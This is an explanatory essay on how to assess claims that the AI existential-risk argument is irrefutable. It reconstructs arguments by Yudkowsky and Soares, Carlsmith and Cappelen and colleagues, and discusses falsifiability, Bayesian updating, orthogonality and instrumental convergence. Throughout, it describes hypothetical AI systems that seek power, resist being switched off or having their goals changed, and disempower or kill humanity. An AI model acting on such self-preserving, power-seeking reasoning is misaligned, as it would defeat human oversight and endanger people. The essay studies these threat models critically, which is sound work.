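# Claims that the existential threat from AI cannot be refuted, and how to assess them

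## What it means to say the threat cannot be refuted

According to the AI risk argument, artificial intelligence (AI) will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Some people who accept the argument add that nobody has managed to refute it, and they count this in its favour. Critics reply both that refutations exist but defenders ignore them, and that defenders built the argument so that nothing could refute it, two replies that are hard to reconcile. To assess any of these claims, a reader has to know what the speaker means by "cannot be refuted". The phrase can stand for at least three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

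### How the argument reached the public

The core idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could keep doing so, each improvement making the next one easier, until it was far more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the idea around 2000. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the blogger Scott Alexander, in a *Book Review* of Yudkowsky's latest book, calls the original AI safety organisation. For years Yudkowsky argued, mostly online, that such a machine would by default be misaligned, meaning that its goals would differ from those its makers intended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in an academic book, *Superintelligence* (2014), and its title is now the usual word for an AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

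Many people first heard of the worry in 2023, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that defenders have published academic books and papers, while critics have made their case mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts. By 2023, Yudkowsky had already stopped expecting a solution. Kraus recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that Yudkowsky announced on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book was already a *New York Times* bestseller when Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed it on a podcast that month, in *Will AI Kill Us All?*.

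Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, summarise the book's thesis as the claim that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very unlike human ones and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They reject this thesis but say the book comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for it, which makes it the best single text to test.

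AI systems have changed a great deal since Yudkowsky began. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls that in 2022 critics could still point out that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 failed to count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and added one. By October 2026, an internal OpenAI model a step beyond GPT-6 had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Newer models are also better at translating, writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without being trained specifically for these tasks. Alexander still places the point where AI passes human intelligence in the future.

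His letter is part of a public dispute with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has doubted AI doomsday scenarios in print since 2018. In the latest exchange, in November, Pinker (2026) noted in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the probability that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. That September, Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and spoken of a strong chance that "we could all die in the immediate future", and industry leaders had called for slower development. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere described the episode in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026) and suspected that established companies might welcome regulation prompted by such fears, since it would keep out new competitors.

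### Three claims in one phrase

Defenders assert that every criticism so far has failed. In *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, Stuart Armstrong wrote that "critics have constantly failed to counter the AI risk argument", and took this as evidence, though not proof, that the argument is sound. His claim is about the history of the debate up to a certain date, and it depends on someone judging whether the criticisms failed. When a reader pressed him, Armstrong granted that this was a judgement call on his part. People who think one of the critics succeeded will consider the claim false, and a good enough new objection would make it false for everyone.

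Critics, by contrast, call the argument irrefutable as a complaint that no observation anyone could make before the catastrophe would count against it. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some observation that people could make. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory which makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs, and none that anyone can test on earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares do not describe their theory this way; they cite misbehaviour by existing models as the kind of thing it predicts. But if the complaint is fair, it undermines the boast that criticism has failed, at least where the criticism rests on data, because an argument that no observation could count against gains no support from surviving observations.

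The remaining claim is that nobody can show the risk to be zero. In a June 2023 essay for his firm a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen complained that when the people he was criticising were asked for a testable hypothesis, they had little to offer except "You can't prove it won't happen!" Some defenders do say something close to that. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has warned, as SciTechDaily reported, that there is no proof that AI can be controlled. Bengio takes a milder position in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he asks for very strong evidence, but not certainty, before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

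Taken literally, the claim that nobody can show the risk from AI is zero is true, but we learn very little from it. The same is true of the risk of a civilisation-ending pandemic next year. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million can agree with the claim, and so can someone who thinks the chance is 95%. Andreessen's complaint also confuses whether an event can be ruled out with whether the theory behind it is testable. Nobody can prove that a given city will escape a large earthquake next year, yet seismologists have theories of earthquakes that make many testable predictions.

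The usual mistake is to switch from one claim to another mid-conversation. Somebody says that no critic has refuted the argument, a sceptic offers an objection, and the defender asks whether the sceptic can be certain that catastrophe won't happen. The sceptic can't, and both come away thinking that the objection failed, although nobody examined it. Critics make the same mistake when they hear a defender admit that the future is uncertain and report this as an admission that the theory is untestable. A simple check is to ask what would make the speaker's claim false. One successful objection would falsify the claim that no critic has refuted the argument. The charge that the argument is unfalsifiable would be false if someone named an observation that would count against it and that people could really make. The claim that nobody can show the risk to be zero would be false only if someone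 demonstrated that catastrophe is impossible, and such a demonstration is hardly ever available in human affairs.

There are also reasons to expect neither a decisive proof nor a decisive refutation of the risk, whichever side is right. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023), who believes the risk is real, describes three obstacles to proving it. The most direct proof would be a detailed, workable account of how everyone could die, but publishing one would create the danger, so defenders have good reason to stay vague. A convincing enough argument would also lead people to act, perhaps in time to prevent what it predicts. Finally, any route to extinction that a human author can describe in full does not, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. Nielsen adds that these obstacles exist whether the worry is well founded or "total baloney", and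 that they also hinder good arguments against the risk.

### What a refutation would have to show

Philosophers call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. To refute an argument is to show that a premise is false or that the conclusion does not follow. Suppose an engineer argues that every dam on clay fails within a century of its construction, that the new dam above a certain town stands on clay, and that it will therefore fail within a century. The argument is valid, since nobody can consistently accept both premises and deny the conclusion. But someone could refute it by finding a dam on clay that has stood for 150 years, which would show that the first premise is false.

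Suppose the visitor finds no such dam, but learns that the engineer took the rule about clay from a register that lists only dams that failed. The visitor has then undercut the premise by showing that the reason given for it does not support it. The register would list only failures whether clay dams nearly always fail or hardly ever do. The rule might still be true, because undercutting a premise removes a reason to believe it without giving a reason to think it false.

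People on both sides mistake undercutting an argument for refuting its conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, compare training an AI to biological evolution, which gave creatures tastes that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that the two processes differ too much for the comparison to be good evidence. If they are right, the comparison does not support the claim that AIs will have alien goals, but it would take further evidence to show that AIs' goals will be friendly.

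Some popular objections neither refute nor undercut the AI risk argument. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct what they call the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today by feeding hype and investment and letting technology executives dominate policy debates. They find its premises poorly supported. Even a sound version, which may be a good reason to change the subject, would not challenge any premise of the AI risk argument, because it concerns the political effects of talking about extinction and not what a superintelligence would do.

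Refuting an argument for a threat does not show that the threat is absent, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. Even if the visitor has refuted the engineer's argument about the clay, the dam may still burst because its spillway is too small. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two main routes from AI to extinction in the literature. One runs through AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests, and the other through accidents and through people who misuse AI, for instance to design a deadly pathogen. A critic who proved that no AI will ever have harmful goals of its own would refute Yudkowsky and Soares but would not rule out extinction by the second route.

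### How evidence should move a belief

Because the claim is unlikely to be either proved or disproved, most of the assessment deals with degrees of belief. A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0% to 100%. A prior is the person's credence before taking a given piece of evidence into account. LaBossiere mentions that some people put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 10%. Someone who starts from that figure has prior odds of 1 to 9 in favor of the claim.

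Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on those odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a worrying result in a safety test is three times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, the Bayes factor is 3. Prior odds of 1 to 9 then become 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a credence of 25%.

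Counting cases shows why this works. If 10 of 100 equally probable futures end in catastrophe, the worrying result turns up in 60% of those, which makes 6, and in 20% of the other 90, which makes 18. Of the 24 futures with that result, 6 are catastrophic, so the credence in catastrophe rises from 10% to 25%. If the test comes out clean, 4 catastrophic futures and 72 others remain, and the credence falls to 4 in 76, about 5%.

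If seeing something would raise credence in a claim, then looking for it and not finding it must lower that credence, by a little or a lot. A claim is unfalsifiable in an exact sense if every possible observation is just as probable when the claim is true as when it is false. Each Bayes factor is then 1, so no observation can change the credence from its prior value. The claim might still be true, but the case for it would rest entirely on whatever justified the prior.

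The same arithmetic shows why it means little that nobody can prove the risk is zero. If someone starts with a credence of 10% and sees ten independent reassuring results, each a third as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, their credence should fall to roughly one in half a million. No number of such results would bring it to zero, but it would already be far below 25%.

The assessment begins by writing the argument out and establishing how strong a conclusion it draws, then tests whether advanced AI would have harmful goals and whether people could prevent or correct them. It next considers how much weight to give the failed refutations, who stayed to argue, and how to calculate a probability from the premises. It ends by comparing the argument's predictions with what AI systems do, reviewing how earlier forecasts of catastrophe turned out, and considering what to do while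 the matter is open.

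## State the argument and the strength of its conclusion

Some critics complain that they cannot find an argument to answer. Barnett and colleagues write that "there is no standard argument to respond to". A commenter on *Against Doom and Pause AI*, a post by the blogger SE Gyges on the forum LessWrong, says that anyone arguing against doom must first construct the argument for it. Defenders may reply that they reached their view from many kinds of evidence rather than from one deduction. Writing the premises down is still useful, because a critic can then point to the one that is false, and a defender can't respond by defending a different premise.

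Philosophers put an argument in standard form, a numbered list of premises with the conclusion at the end. To convert prose to this form, they first write the conclusion as a complete sentence, keeping any "if" or "probably". Then they list each of the author's reasons as a separate premise. If someone could accept every premise and still deny the conclusion, a premise is missing, and the fair course is to add one that the author would accept. Finally, they check that each important word keeps the same meaning throughout.

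### Two premises and four ways to survive

The shortest version comes from three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
3. Therefore, AI systems will destroy humanity.

The argument is valid, so anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one premise. Cappelen and colleagues call each way of doing so a survival story and describe four.

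In a technical plateau, the science is too hard, and researchers never learn how to make an AI that could threaten humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research before anyone learns how. Either way, AI systems do not become extremely powerful, so the opening premise is false.

In the other two stories, that premise is true but the "if" premise is false, because extremely powerful AIs exist and humanity survives. In the alignment story, the AIs have no goals that would lead them to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, some do, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

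Indifferent AIs would be enough for the alignment story, even if they lacked excellent morals. They might, for instance, care only about obscure mathematics or leave Earth to explore space. A technical plateau has to rule out more than superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues think that millions of human-level AIs in charge of much of the economy and many weapons could also destroy humanity, as could terrorists with a powerful enough AI. They also consider a period of a few thousand years, so a ban that collapses after a century doesn't count as a cultural plateau.

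Given this list, a sceptic who finds catastrophe far-fetched has to say how humanity survives, and that account may be just as speculative. But Cappelen and colleagues call these the main paths to survival, and there may be others. For example, humanity might survive because several powerful AIs with harmful goals keep one another in check without human monitoring, a case that fits neither alignment nor oversight very well. A defender of the argument who rules out all four stories therefore still has to argue that no fifth one is plausible.

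### From a passage about the book to its premises

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make their case in prose, and the publisher's summary of it is short enough to practise on. According to the summary, AIs that are smart enough will form their own goals, which will "put them in conflict with us", and "if it comes to conflict, an artificial superintelligence would crush us". Copied out line by line, with the title as the conclusion, this becomes:

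1. Sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that put them in conflict with people.
2. If it comes to conflict, a superintelligence will crush people.
3. Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die.

This argument is not yet valid, partly because "conflict" changes its meaning. In the first line it means that the AI and people have incompatible goals, and in the second it means a fight. Two companies that bid for the same contract have conflicting goals, but they do not usually attack each other. Crushing people also does not imply killing them all, since most countries that lose a war still have inhabitants.

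The title also leaves out the condition about today's methods, which a second review of the book, also called *Book Review* but not by Alexander, puts back in. With the gaps filled, the argument looks like this:

1. If anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will have goals that conflict with human interests.
2. A superintelligence with such goals will act against people, and will not obey them, bargain with them or leave them alone.
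3. If a superintelligence acts against people, they will not be able to stop it.
4. If people cannot stop it, its actions will kill everyone.
5. Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

In *More Was Possible*, a review in *Asterisk*, Clara Collier complains that the book does not fully explain its premises. Yudkowsky and Soares do address the premises missing from the summary, though. Their online *Resources for Chapter 5* lists the chapter's questions, including what motive an AI would have for wiping people out, whether it would value them as trading partners, and why it wouldn't leave them alone in such a big universe. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, the next chapter covers how an AI inside a computer could threaten people and beat them in a fight.

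*The Problem*, a 2025 essay from MIRI, the authors' institute, gives the reasoning behind these premises. It first claims that AI progress will not stop at the human level. It then argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, because solving a long and difficult problem requires holding on to an objective when obstacles come up. The chess program Stockfish already does this in a small way, changing its plan in response to the opponent's moves while still playing to win.

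MIRI expects the goals to be wrong because developers have no method for choosing or checking the goals of a modern AI. They create it by running a training process that automatically adjusts a huge network, rather than by designing it part by part. Finally, MIRI considers wrong goals lethal because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means, such as power and resources, serve very different final goals. An AI whose only goal was to move a ball up a hill would still be more likely to succeed if nobody could switch it off.

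The conclusion is conditional, which critics often overlook. If scientists never work out how to build a superintelligence, or governments ban it, then nobody builds one and the title remains true. Both plateau stories therefore contradict the two-premise argument but not the book's thesis, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want development to stop. A reviewer for the magazine *Reason* misses this in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, claiming they believe that AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines. A critic who argues that superintelligence is a century away may well be right, but that would not make the title false.

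### Carlsmith's six premises

The most detailed of the three versions is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand, with reasonable accuracy, what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", and argues that by 2070:

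1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
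5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each line is conditional on the earlier ones being true. For example, someone judging whether power-seeking would grow until it disempowered humanity should assume that AI systems have already sought power and done great damage.

Carlsmith tries to assume less than earlier authors did. His argument does not depend on a sudden leap in AI abilities, on AIs rapidly improving themselves, or on one AI or company dominating the world. He also avoids treating an AI as maximising a single score. Showing that AI will improve gradually would therefore challenge some versions of the AI risk argument, but wouldn't refute his.

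Even the same argument can come out differently when someone else writes it down. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own claims, which are close to his but not identical. One of them is that some AI systems will know that they are AIs and know whether they are in training or in use. A reader who doubts this finds a line to reject in the later version and no such line in Carlsmith's list. The three main versions differ much more:

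| | Two premises | The book | Six premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will people build the dangerous AI? | Yes | Left open | Yes, by 2070 |
| Which AI is dangerous? | Any that could destroy humanity, including huge numbers of human-level systems | A superintelligence made with anything like present methods | Systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power |
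| What causes the harm? | The AI's goals, or people who misuse the AI | The AI's goals | Power-seeking due to faulty goals |
| What happens to people? | They die out, nearly die out or lose their autonomy | They all die | Nearly all of them permanently lose power |

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most extreme claim about what happens to people, but they do not need to show that anyone will build the AI. Carlsmith must defend a date and a claim about incentives, though his conclusion does not require him to show that anyone dies.

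### Signs of a bad reconstruction

An undefined key term is the easiest fault to miss. Suppose someone argues that AI will become extremely powerful, and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If "extremely powerful" means "better than people at most office work" in the first premise and "able to overcome all human resistance" in the second, both premises may be plausible, but only because they are about different kinds of AI. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this by using the term only for AI with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, though this makes their first premise harder to establish.

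Another fault is a premise that repeats the conclusion in different words. *Reason*'s reviewer accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their conclusion in the definition of intelligence. If "intelligent" simply meant "good at getting what it wants", it would be true by definition that people lose to a far more intelligent opponent, and we would learn nothing about real computers. A reader can check for this fault by replacing the term with its definition and seeing whether any premise becomes true by definition. Carlsmith's argument passes this check because by "more intelligent" he means only better at things like planning, learning and communicating, and he expressly excludes a broader sense such as achieving objectives.

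MIRI does less well. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in "all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones", which almost guarantees that people would lose a war against it. This definition is legitimate as long as its author argues separately that such AIs will exist. But it would be a mistake to define superintelligence by military superiority and then treat an AI's success in mathematics as enough to show that superintelligence is near.

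The most common fault is probably to conclude that something will happen because it can. MIRI writes in *The problem* that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. It doesn't follow that the goals it will have are bad. There are a huge number of ways to arrange bricks in a useless heap, but that doesn't mean builders will produce one. The argument needs a further premise about how an AI gets its goals, and MIRI supplies one when it says that developers cannot choose the goals that training produces. Carlsmith deals with a similar gap, between what people could build and what they will build, by including a separate premise about incentives.

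### What counts as destroying humanity

Cappelen and colleagues count three outcomes as the destruction of humanity. In extinction, everybody dies. In near-extinction, the population falls drastically and stays low for thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. The definition excludes a mere loss of control, in which AIs hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

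If AIs ran every government and nobody could vote them out, but people were otherwise free to choose their work, friends and religion, Cappelen and colleagues would say that humanity had survived. If the AIs also decided where people lived and what they did all day, Cappelen and colleagues would say that humanity had not survived, even though nobody had died. Both cases are existential catastrophes if the term covers every permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong in both cases, because they predict that everyone dies.

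A wide definition of existential threat leaves defenders with less to prove. They don't have to explain why AIs that are already in charge would bother to kill everyone. Showing that AIs would keep people alive would refute the claim that everyone dies, but not the wider claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October 2026, discusses why extinction requires a separate analysis from other catastrophes. Cappelen and colleagues list among the alignment stories a future in which humans live in a kind of wildlife refuge, but concede in a footnote that on some definitions this would not fully count as survival.

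A wide definition also covers outcomes that some people might accept. Carlsmith addresses this by stating, as a separate final premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He objects only to a loss of power that AI systems impose after people have lost control of them, and does not assume that humans should always keep power. Someone who thinks a world run by AIs could turn out well can accept his earlier premises and reject the final one.

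It is an error to argue for an existential threat in the wide sense and then announce one in the narrow sense. For example, a speaker may give reasons to expect that people will lose political control, but leave the audience believing that everyone will die. Readers can detect this by asking whether people are still alive in the predicted future, and which of the speaker's premises establishes the answer.

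### How strong the conclusion is

Even people who agree on what "destroy humanity" means may draw conclusions of very different strength:

- AI could destroy humanity.
- There is a chance of this that is worth acting on.
- AI probably will destroy humanity.
- AI almost certainly will destroy humanity.

A defender can show that AI could destroy humanity by describing one coherent way for it to happen. To show that the chance is worth acting on, they have to make the premises plausible together and address the downsides of acting. The claim that AI will probably destroy humanity requires catastrophe to be more likely than all the ways of surviving combined, and the claim that it almost certainly will requires those ways to offer almost no chance of survival. Refuting the claim of near-certainty therefore does not refute the weaker claims, and showing that AI could destroy humanity does little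 to support the stronger ones.

The same people often state the claim at different strengths. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no qualification except the "if". But when the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked Soares what it meant, Soares said that the death of everyone on the planet was "the most likely outcome" of building superintelligence. The second *Book Review* would add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees with the thesis. MIRI calls extinction the "default outcome", meaning the outcome if governments do not step in, and its research leaders consider extinction more than 90% likely in that case. None of these statements is a forecast that humanity will die out, since governments may step in.

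The comments on Gyges's post show how people can confuse conclusions of different strengths. Gyges attacks the claim that sufficiently advanced AI will "almost certainly" kill everyone, and the inference that the only rational response is a complete ban for a long time or forever. One commenter replied that most believers in doom would agree that it is not inevitable, but think it "still likely". The commenter compared Gyges to someone who argues that it is possible to build a large bridge at the first attempt, when the worry is that the teams racing to build it will make critical errors.

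Another commenter objected that defenders don't answer someone disputing certain extinction when they move the goalposts back to "Possible Extinction or Probable Dystopia". That phrase weakens the claim in two ways, from certain to possible and from extinction to a bad future in which people survive. The same commenter quoted Yudkowsky to show that somebody does hold the strong claim, but in the quotation Yudkowsky calls the death of everyone "the most likely result", which means it is probable rather than inevitable.

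Defending the weaker claim can be legitimate. If most defenders believed all along that doom is likely but not certain, the commenter was right that Gyges had picked the easier target. It becomes a trick when the defender returns to near-certainty once the critic has left, or keeps recommending a policy that only near-certainty would justify. The remedy is to write down the strength of the conclusion before the discussion starts. If the defender then retreats to a weaker conclusion, the critic can ask whether they now give up the stronger one, and whether they would still recommend the same policy.

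The disagreement may also be smaller than it looked. Gyges regards AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way physics and biology are and perhaps more so, and supports safety evaluations and rules about when companies may release a model. This in effect accepts that there is a chance worth acting on. Gyges disagrees with Yudkowsky about the two stronger conclusions and the ban.

A stronger conclusion also needs more premises. One reader of *The Problem* on LessWrong objected that MIRI's case depends on a very fast takeoff, in which AI quickly goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The reader would have been less critical if MIRI had concluded only that AI is extremely dangerous and human survival uncertain. If people had several years to study nearly human-level AIs, they might find a way to control the later ones. A defender has to rule that out to claim near-certainty,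 but not to claim a serious risk.

### When an argument succeeds

A sound argument, meaning a valid one with true premises, may still give nobody a reason to change their mind. An example is the argument that either the Moon is made of cheese or AI will destroy humanity, the Moon is not made of cheese, and therefore AI will destroy humanity. If AI will destroy humanity, this argument is sound. If it won't, the same argument with "AI will not destroy humanity" substituted throughout is sound instead. One of the two must be sound, but nobody can tell which without already knowing whether AI will destroy humanity.

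The philosopher Graham Oppy requires more of a successful argument than soundness. In *Prospects for Successful Proofs of Theism or Atheism*, he imagines a believer and an atheist who are both well informed and know each other's views. If one asserts a premise that the other is known to reject, that gives the other no reason to reconsider. A premise the listener has never thought about does little better, because learning that it supports a conclusion they reject gives them some reason to suspect it is false.

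Oppy finds an argument interesting only when the listener already accepts every premise but has not noticed what follows from them. The argument then exposes an inconsistency in the listener's beliefs, whether or not the speaker accepts the premises. The listener can remove the inconsistency by accepting the conclusion or by giving up a premise. Oppy thinks an argument about God succeeds only if it exposes such an inconsistency in the beliefs of well-informed opponents. He thinks the usual short arguments are unlikely to do that, because experts would have noticed such a simple inconsistency long ago.

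The two-premise argument fails this standard for anyone who has thought about it and denies that powerful AIs would destroy humanity. Refutations have to meet the same standard. A critic who merely asserts that AIs will be friendly gives defenders of the argument no reason to change their minds.

The survival stories have a better chance. Suppose somebody feels sure that humanity will survive but, when questioned, also thinks that AI will keep improving, that no ban would last, that nobody knows how to give an AI safe goals, and that people could not reliably catch a dangerous one. These beliefs are hard to reconcile unless the person can name another way to survive. They may not strictly contradict one another, but Oppy also counts beliefs as inconsistent if the probabilities assigned to them are inconsistent, and many people have never considered the four stories together.

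In Oppy's ideal debate, people share their evidence first and then use arguments only to address whatever they still disagree about. The comparison with God fits less well here, because new evidence about AI appears every month. Pinker has argued against AI doomsday scenarios for years, so repeating the two premises to him would give him no new reason to worry, but an experiment on how training shapes an AI's goals might.

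## Test the premise that advanced AI would have harmful goals

The book's argument begins with two claims: that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods will have goals that conflict with human interests, and that it will act against people to achieve them. Together, these claims form the premise that advanced AI would have harmful goals, meaning goals that would lead it to kill or permanently disempower people. The alignment survival story, in which powerful AIs have no such goals, contradicts this premise.

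Defenders usually support this premise in four ways. They use the orthogonality thesis to answer the hope that a clever enough AI would automatically be good. They use instrumental convergence to argue that even a harmless-sounding goal would bring an AI into conflict with people. The counting argument and the comparison with evolution are both reasons to expect that training will produce the wrong goals. How much an objection weakens the premise therefore depends on which argument it refutes. If the comparison with evolution fails, the counting argument may still show that wrong goals are likely. Showing that wrong goals rarely lead to conflict would weaken the premise more, because their likelihood would then hardly matter.

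### Orthogonality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

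Yudkowsky and Soares give a short argument for the thesis in *Orthogonality*, part of the online material for their book. They describe someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. However intelligent this person is, they won't stop making cubes because the work is boring. If one mind can work out how to make cubes for money, another could do the same calculations and act on them with no further purpose. Such an AI might be far better than people at working out which action is the most moral, but the answer would not affect what it did.

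*The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains the most direct objection. Its author grants that we can imagine a brilliant machine that only wants paperclips, but says the important question is whether an agent 100,000 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would figure out that some things aren't worth doing.

Bostrom had already considered a version of this. He argues that even if there are moral facts, and even if they motivate everyone who fully understands them, an AI might be a superb planner and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants. Bostrom adds that an agent might have standing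 desires strong enough to override any moral insight. The forum post's author replies that developers can't simply program such desires into an AI. That is true of present methods, but training could produce such desires without anyone intending it.

If the objection is right, it refutes the orthogonality thesis and probably the whole premise. But it requires four claims to be true together, namely that moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, that a superintelligence would discover them, that the discovery would change its behaviour, and that those truths favour keeping people alive and free. Philosophers dispute the first claim, and the others do not follow from it, so for most readers the objection will lower the probability of the premise without refuting it. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that all four claims are true should cut their credence in harmful goals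 by about a tenth.

Critics also object to how defenders use the thesis. *Orthogonality* concedes that the thesis doesn't show how easy or hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal, and Bostrom makes the same point in a footnote. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* accuses people who worry about AI of switching between the claim that intelligence can exist without good motives and the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between the two. Gyges makes a similar accusation in *Counting Arguments and AI* but accepts that Bostrom's original thesis is roughly correct.

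This criticism doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, but it undercuts the thesis as evidence that bad goals are likely. The thesis counters the idea that intelligence alone will make an AI safe, so it gives readers who never held that idea no reason to become more worried. Arguing that an AI will probably want something terrible because it could want anything again treats a possible outcome as a likely one.

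### Instrumental convergence

Like MIRI's AI with the ball, an AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to resist any change to its goal, because it will calculate more digits if it keeps that goal. Better algorithms and technology and more energy would help too. Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means because they serve almost any final goal. He writes that if the AI ever expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

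Giving the AI a modest goal may not solve the problem. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources afterwards to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the AI would continue as long as no other action served its goal better.

Bostrom also lists many exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises. More intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. An agent may not gather resources if its technology makes this inefficient or if equally powerful rivals stand in the way. The thesis is most convincing for a superintelligence with no rivals. It could launch one self-copying space probe and eventually collect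 the resources of other star systems, so even a very small benefit would justify the effort.

In *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, Rory Svarc of Arb Research accepts that AIs may seek some power but denies that this is enough. Svarc points out that Bostrom's thesis leaves open how much power an agent will seek and what it will give up to get it. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his best interests, however much he already has.

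The argument requires a much stronger claim, which Svarc calls Instrumental Power Risk. This is the claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is the AI's best chance of achieving its goals all things considered, even if this destroys humanity. "All things considered" matters because a capable AI might have many goals, including deferring to people, avoiding violence or respecting certain procedures. Svarc compares AIs to nation-states, which plan for the long term, favour some people over others and come into serious conflict. Even so, anyone arguing that states will destroy humanity would have to describe a mechanism, perhaps one involving nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them.

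*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds a similar gap in Bostrom's definition. He states that certain means would raise the chances of achieving many goals, and infers that many agents are likely to pursue those means. The paper calls these claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and argues that the first doesn't imply the second, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. For example, a million pounds would help with almost anything a person might want, but few people rob banks to get it. Defenders of the inference would have to show that AIs will care so little about the consequences that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to gain power.

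A defender can answer that fear of being caught by the police keeps many people from robbing banks. A superintelligence would have no such fear, so only its own values would hold it back. Bostrom's point about falling costs also weakens the comparison with the father, since even an AI that cared about one small region of space could use distant resources to defend it better. These are good replies, but they make instrumental convergence depend on the other supports. Instrumental convergence can show that an AI with no concern for people would be dangerous, but whether the AI will lack that concern depends on how training shapes its goals.

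Philosophers have also used formal models to test the thesis that agents seek power by default. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, and concludes that the thesis contains at least some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, controlling a laboratory would give an AI more power to cure a disease, but controlling a television station would give it more power to win an election. Total control of the world would include both, which helps explain why Tarsney finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. His result therefore favours Yudkowsky and Soares, who write about superintelligence, more than it favours anyone who expects moderately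 capable systems to grab power.

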